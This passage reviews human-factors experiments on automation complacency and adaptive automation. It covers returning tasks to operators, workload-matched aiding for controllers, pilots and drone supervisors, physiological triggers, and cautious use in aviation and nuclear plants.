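*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a computer simulation of a network of simple linked units, which learns by adjusting the strength of the links. The model reproduced the decline in monitoring, the advantage of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the recovery after control returns to the operator. A single model can therefore produce all four effects, but this does not show that people recover in the same way, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

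### A larger test found no significant benefit

Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested the effect again with 60 people. They were mainly comparing the original Multi-Attribute Task Battery with its successor, MATB-II. Four groups used either the old or the new version, on either a cathode-ray or a flat screen, and all four got the gauges back halfway through. A fifth group used the old version on a cathode-ray screen and never got the gauges back.

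Returning the gauges had no significant effect on monitoring, which seriously challenges the earlier result. Mustapha Mouloua was an author of both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The equipment doesn't obviously explain it either, because one of the groups that got the gauges back had the same software and type of screen as the control group.

This null result does not prove that returning the task has no effect. With equal groups, that closest comparison would have had only 12 people on each side, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, though a difference as large as 60% against 30% would have been much harder to miss. Stader and colleagues found significant differences in monitoring between the two versions of the battery, so fairly small changes to the display or the task can affect how many failures people catch. The benefit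 of returning a task may depend on such details, or it may be smaller than the 1990s experiments suggested.

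## Adding automation when the operator falls behind

Software can also take over work when the operator has too much to do, an approach called adaptive aiding. Morris and Rouse tested an early version in 1986 and found that help with locating targets improved people's performance in a simulated aerial search. Parasuraman and his colleagues later tried it with air traffic controllers, pilots and people supervising robots.

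### Air traffic controllers in heavy traffic

Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman published the air traffic experiment in 1997. Experienced controllers handled simulated airport arrivals, sometimes with a tool called the Descent Advisor, which calculated flight paths, detected conflicts and suggested solutions. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes three arrangements: controllers never had the tool, always had it, or had it only when traffic was heavy.

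The experimenters estimated workload from physiological measures such as pupil diameter. Pupils respond mainly to light, but they also widen slightly with mental effort. Hilburn explained in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999) that air traffic simulations suit such measures because experimenters can control the lighting without making the task less realistic.

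According to Kaber and colleagues, workload increased least when the aid came on only in heavy traffic. The result deserves some confidence because the participants were experienced controllers and the tool was already in field trials. But controllers in this condition had no help when traffic was light, so their workload may have increased less only because it started higher. In heavy traffic, pupil diameter was about the same with constant aid as with no aid, perhaps because it had already reached its upper limit.

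In the adaptive condition, the aid switched on when traffic became heavy, and the physiological measures only recorded the outcome. Controllers in the constant and adaptive conditions then had the same aid, so any real difference between them in heavy traffic would have to come from the aid switching on or from how they had worked beforehand.

To find out which parts of a controller's work an adaptive system should help with, Kaber and colleagues had forty students control simulated traffic while monitoring gauges as a secondary task. The students adapted better when the automation helped them gather information or carry out actions than when it helped them analyze information or make decisions. The Descent Advisor helps with analysis and decisions, so the 1997 result seems to conflict with this one. The controllers' experience may explain the difference, since an expert can judge a suggested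 flight path more quickly than a student.

### Good and bad timing

An adaptive system could give operators help when they are busy and practice when they are not. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested this combination in another chapter of the volume that Scerbo and Mouloua edited. Their test followed a 1985 proposal by Hancock and two colleagues to match automation to workload.

Twenty-four pilots from Embry-Riddle University spent an hour on a modified Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with a realistic engine display in place of the four gauges. They steered and managed the fuel while imperfect software monitored the engines. To imitate takeoff, cruise and landing, the experimenters made steering difficult for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and difficult again for 20. The aid held the altitude, so pilots had to steer in only one dimension. The group that got well-timed changes also took over engine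 monitoring from the software for ten minutes in the middle of the session.

| Group (eight pilots each) | Difficult steering | Easy steering | Difficult steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to workload | Altitude aid | Engines returned to pilot | Altitude aid |
| Badly timed | Engines returned to pilot | Altitude aid | Engines returned to pilot |
| Control | No change | No change | No change |

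The matched group did significantly better than the other two on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. It also caught significantly more of the software's failures, and this advantage lasted after the engine task went back to the software. The badly timed group did no better than the control group and sometimes scored lower. Parasuraman and his co-authors called the badly timed treatment "clumsy automation", Earl Wiener's term for automation that helps least when people need it most.

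The groups also differed in how much help and extra work they got. The matched group had the aid in two phases and the engines in one, while the badly timed group had the aid in one phase and the engines in two. Less help and more work could have hurt the badly timed group's performance regardless of timing. No group had altitude aid throughout, or only the aid or only the return, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The experimenters had fixed the timetable in advance, and no software measured the pilots' workload.

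The badly timed group got the engines back in the first phase but did not monitor them better afterward, although the 1996 experiment on returning a task suggested that they would. Perhaps a return helps only people who have attention to spare. It may also have come too early, since monitoring took about 20 minutes to decline in earlier experiments by Parasuraman's group.

### Supervising an aircraft and a ground vehicle

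In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used each person's performance to trigger automation. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions.

The aircraft flew a set route and marked 20 possible targets, and the participant had six seconds to identify each one. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, at obstacles or places of interest, and waited for instructions. Meanwhile, the participant listened for a personal call sign among 20 messages and answered questions such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector. An icon on the map moved eight times per mission, and the participant was supposed to press the space bar each time.

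People often miss such changes, especially if something else flashes at the same moment. Psychologists call this change blindness. In a preliminary experiment, also with 16 people, participants noticed 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35% of the others. Parasuraman and colleagues treated noticing changes as a sign of situation awareness and used it to trigger the automation.

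The aid, automatic target recognition, identified the aircraft's targets, though participants still had to keep track of the results. Each person completed four missions in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, the aid never came on. In the static condition, it came on halfway through for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the four map changes so far. Once on, it stayed on until the mission ended.

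| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to respond to call sign in the second half (seconds) | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| Rated workload for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Before the aid came on, detection did not differ significantly between the conditions. Afterward, people in the adaptive condition noticed significantly more map changes than people in the static condition, responded faster to their call signs and reported a lower workload. Answers to the questions did not differ significantly, but each half had only two questions. The aid had no measurable effect on how people handled the ground vehicle. Parasuraman and colleagues had also expected adaptive aid to matter more when the call signs were harder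 to monitor, but they found no significant evidence of this.

The increase from 42.9% to 57.8% is a relative gain of about 35%. One passage of the paper gives the gain as 54%, which does not match the averages, while the discussion gives 34%.

### Whether targeting the aid explains the result

Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the advantage to helping particular people when they needed it. This is unlikely, because by their own count the software withheld the aid in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same aid at the same point in the mission as in the static condition.

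Four missions are too few to explain the 15-point gap. They make up 6.25% of the adaptive average, so even if withholding the aid had raised detection in them from zero to 100%, the average would have risen by only about six points. The statistical results were also the same when Parasuraman and colleagues excluded the participants who had not received the aid. The most natural reading of their published figures is that targeting was unimportant, though they did not draw that conclusion.

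It is unclear what produced the gap. With 16 participants, chance could explain some of it, but probably not the whole pattern, because the difference in workload was highly significant. If participants knew which condition they were in, they may have taken the adaptive aid turning on as a warning that they were doing badly and watched the map more closely. The two conditions may also have differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

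Parasuraman and colleagues found further support when they compared the three people who did not get the aid in one set of missions with the 13 who did. The three had noticed more changes in the first half, but the two groups were about equal in the second. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that adaptive automation evens out performance. Some evening out would happen anyway, because four changes are a very small sample. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run has a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four, and after such a low score will probably do better next time without help.

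A stronger test would set the threshold so that only about half the participants qualified for help. Each participant who qualified would have a partner who got the aid on the same schedule, regardless of the partner's own performance. Any advantage over the partners would then have to come from matching the aid to the participant's performance.

### Later experiments with drones and robots

In *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) counted the 2009 experiment as evidence for adaptive automation. They did not comment on how rarely the software had withheld the aid. They also described several later experiments, which had mixed results.

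Two of these involved members of the 2009 team. In 2010, Cosenzo and colleagues used a similar reconnaissance task but provided automation according to the number of targets on the display. They found no difference between the manual, static and adaptive conditions in workload or in how many map changes people noticed. In 2011, de Visser and Parasuraman provided automation when people had more vehicles to supervise. Target detection did not improve, but adaptive automation did better than static automation on measures of workload, situation awareness and trust. Neither experiment reproduced the gain in detection, though neither was a direct replication because the triggers were different.

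Calhoun, Ward and Ruff had more success in 2011 with a trigger based on performance. The level of automation rose when people supervising drones did badly and fell when they did well. People with this adaptive automation analyzed images better than people with static automation and reported a lower workload. A follow-up in 2012 also found faster and more accurate performance, but no significant difference in workload. These results favor changing the level of automation over keeping it fixed, but they are weaker evidence for the trigger because static automation was the only comparison. In the 2013 experiment with 24 people, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues compared performance-based changes with changes on a timer and found no significant difference between the two groups.

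### Overload and disengagement

In 2009, the system took a task away from participants when they missed too many changes on a map. The performance-based system in 1996 had a very similar trigger but the opposite response, giving participants a task back when they missed too many failures.

Each remedy suited its experiment. In the 1996 experiment, the software was already monitoring the gauges, and the problem was that people had stopped checking it. In the 2009 experiment, participants were doing everything by hand when the trigger took its measurement, and there was some evidence that their workload was causing the misses. In the preliminary experiment, doubling the number of aircraft targets cut detection of changes that did not coincide with a flash from 42% to 28%.

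In a working aircraft or control room, the cause of a missed signal may be much less clear. An inattentive operator may become even less attentive if the system automates another task, and an overloaded one may fall further behind if the system hands a task back. The badly timed changes in the 1999 experiment suggest that the wrong response would help little.

A 2007 experiment by Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi, which O'Hara and Higgins described, also suggests that the right change depends on the demands of the task. Students played the video game Tetris, sometimes with automation that showed where a falling block would land. They did better on the difficult version when the game switched from manual to automatic, and on the easy version when it switched from automatic to manual. The switches followed a fixed schedule and disrupted play in both directions, even when the change suited the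 task.

A designer therefore has to measure workload as well as performance, for example by counting the tasks waiting for the operator or measuring mental effort. When an operator misses signals, adding automation is a reasonable response if the workload is high, but giving a task back makes more sense if it is low. Overload and inattention can also occur together. People in the group's early experiments neglected the automated gauges only when they had other work to do, so their inattention was partly a way of coping with a heavy load.

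Some misses have neither cause. In the 2009 simulation, half the map changes coincided with a flash elsewhere on the screen, and in the preliminary experiment people rarely noticed such changes even when they had fewer targets to identify. A clearer display might prevent more of these misses than any change in how work is divided between the operator and the automation.

### Triggers based on physiological signals

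Physiological measures could help distinguish an overloaded operator from a disengaged one. In 1996, Byrne and Parasuraman argued for using them, but noted that emotion, speech and the surroundings can also affect the signals, and that physical responses to the same load vary from person to person.

In one of the better tests, from 2003, Sebok and colleagues had students do a tracking task while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity, according to O'Hara and Higgins. One group received automation when the EEG indicated that their workload had risen. A second group received it on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload. Comparing the first two groups isolates the value of timing help to the individual, which the 2009 experiment could not do. However,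 the tracking task was much simpler than flying an aircraft or supervising several vehicles.

In 2007, Wilson and Russell used a more complex task, in which participants controlled four drones. When signals from the brain, heart and eyes showed a high load, the system slowed the targets and made messages easier to reach. Performance improved by 50% compared with no aid, but slower targets would probably help almost anyone at any time.

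The automation may also switch on and off repeatedly if a measurement fluctuates quickly around the threshold. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a system should wait briefly to see whether a change in the operator's state lasts. Waiting reduces needless switches but loses some of the speed that makes physiological signals attractive.

Measures of workload may also conflict. In an air traffic experiment that Hilburn described in the 1999 volume, pupil measurements suggested that controllers had less work when pilots told them about maneuvers in advance, but in heavy traffic the controllers themselves reported less work when pilots didn't tell them. A system that combined the two measures would need a rule for such cases.

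In research on pilots, measuring workload is still a basic problem. *A Bayesian Multivariate Approach to Quantifying Pilot Physiology for Adaptive Automation* (2025) estimated mental workload from physiological data on five instrument-rated pilots. Such estimates could eventually control automation, but the system would also have to respond to them during a flight and improve the pilot's performance.

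### Use outside the laboratory

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the wider literature and concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance but affects situation awareness and workload less consistently. They wrote that workload is likely to be lower than with manual control but higher than with static automation, because changes interrupt people and require them to work out what the system is doing. By their account, the large drop in workload in the 2009 experiment is unusual.

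They found only one experiment, the 1996 study, that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures. They also warned that most of the research used students and simplified desktop simulations. A nuclear plant has a trained crew, more complicated controls and far more tasks, so a benefit found in the laboratory might shrink or disappear there.

The problems caused by switching also matter more in an aircraft or a power plant. An operator who misses a change may act as if the previous arrangement still applied. In a US Army review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) recommended clear signals about when and why control is shifting, and ample warning before the automation returns control. They considered systems that respond to both overload and underload promising, but wrote that current systems often rely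 on the pilot to select the automation.

Nuclear power has been similarly cautious. O'Hara and Higgins wrote that the industry's adaptive systems change at the operator's command and that other triggers were unlikely in the near term. They describe a limited exception in a design by the reactor company NuScale, where an unplanned shutdown would automatically silence the affected reactor's alarms and rearrange the main display. This changes what operators see and hear in response to an event in the plant, without measuring how they are coping.
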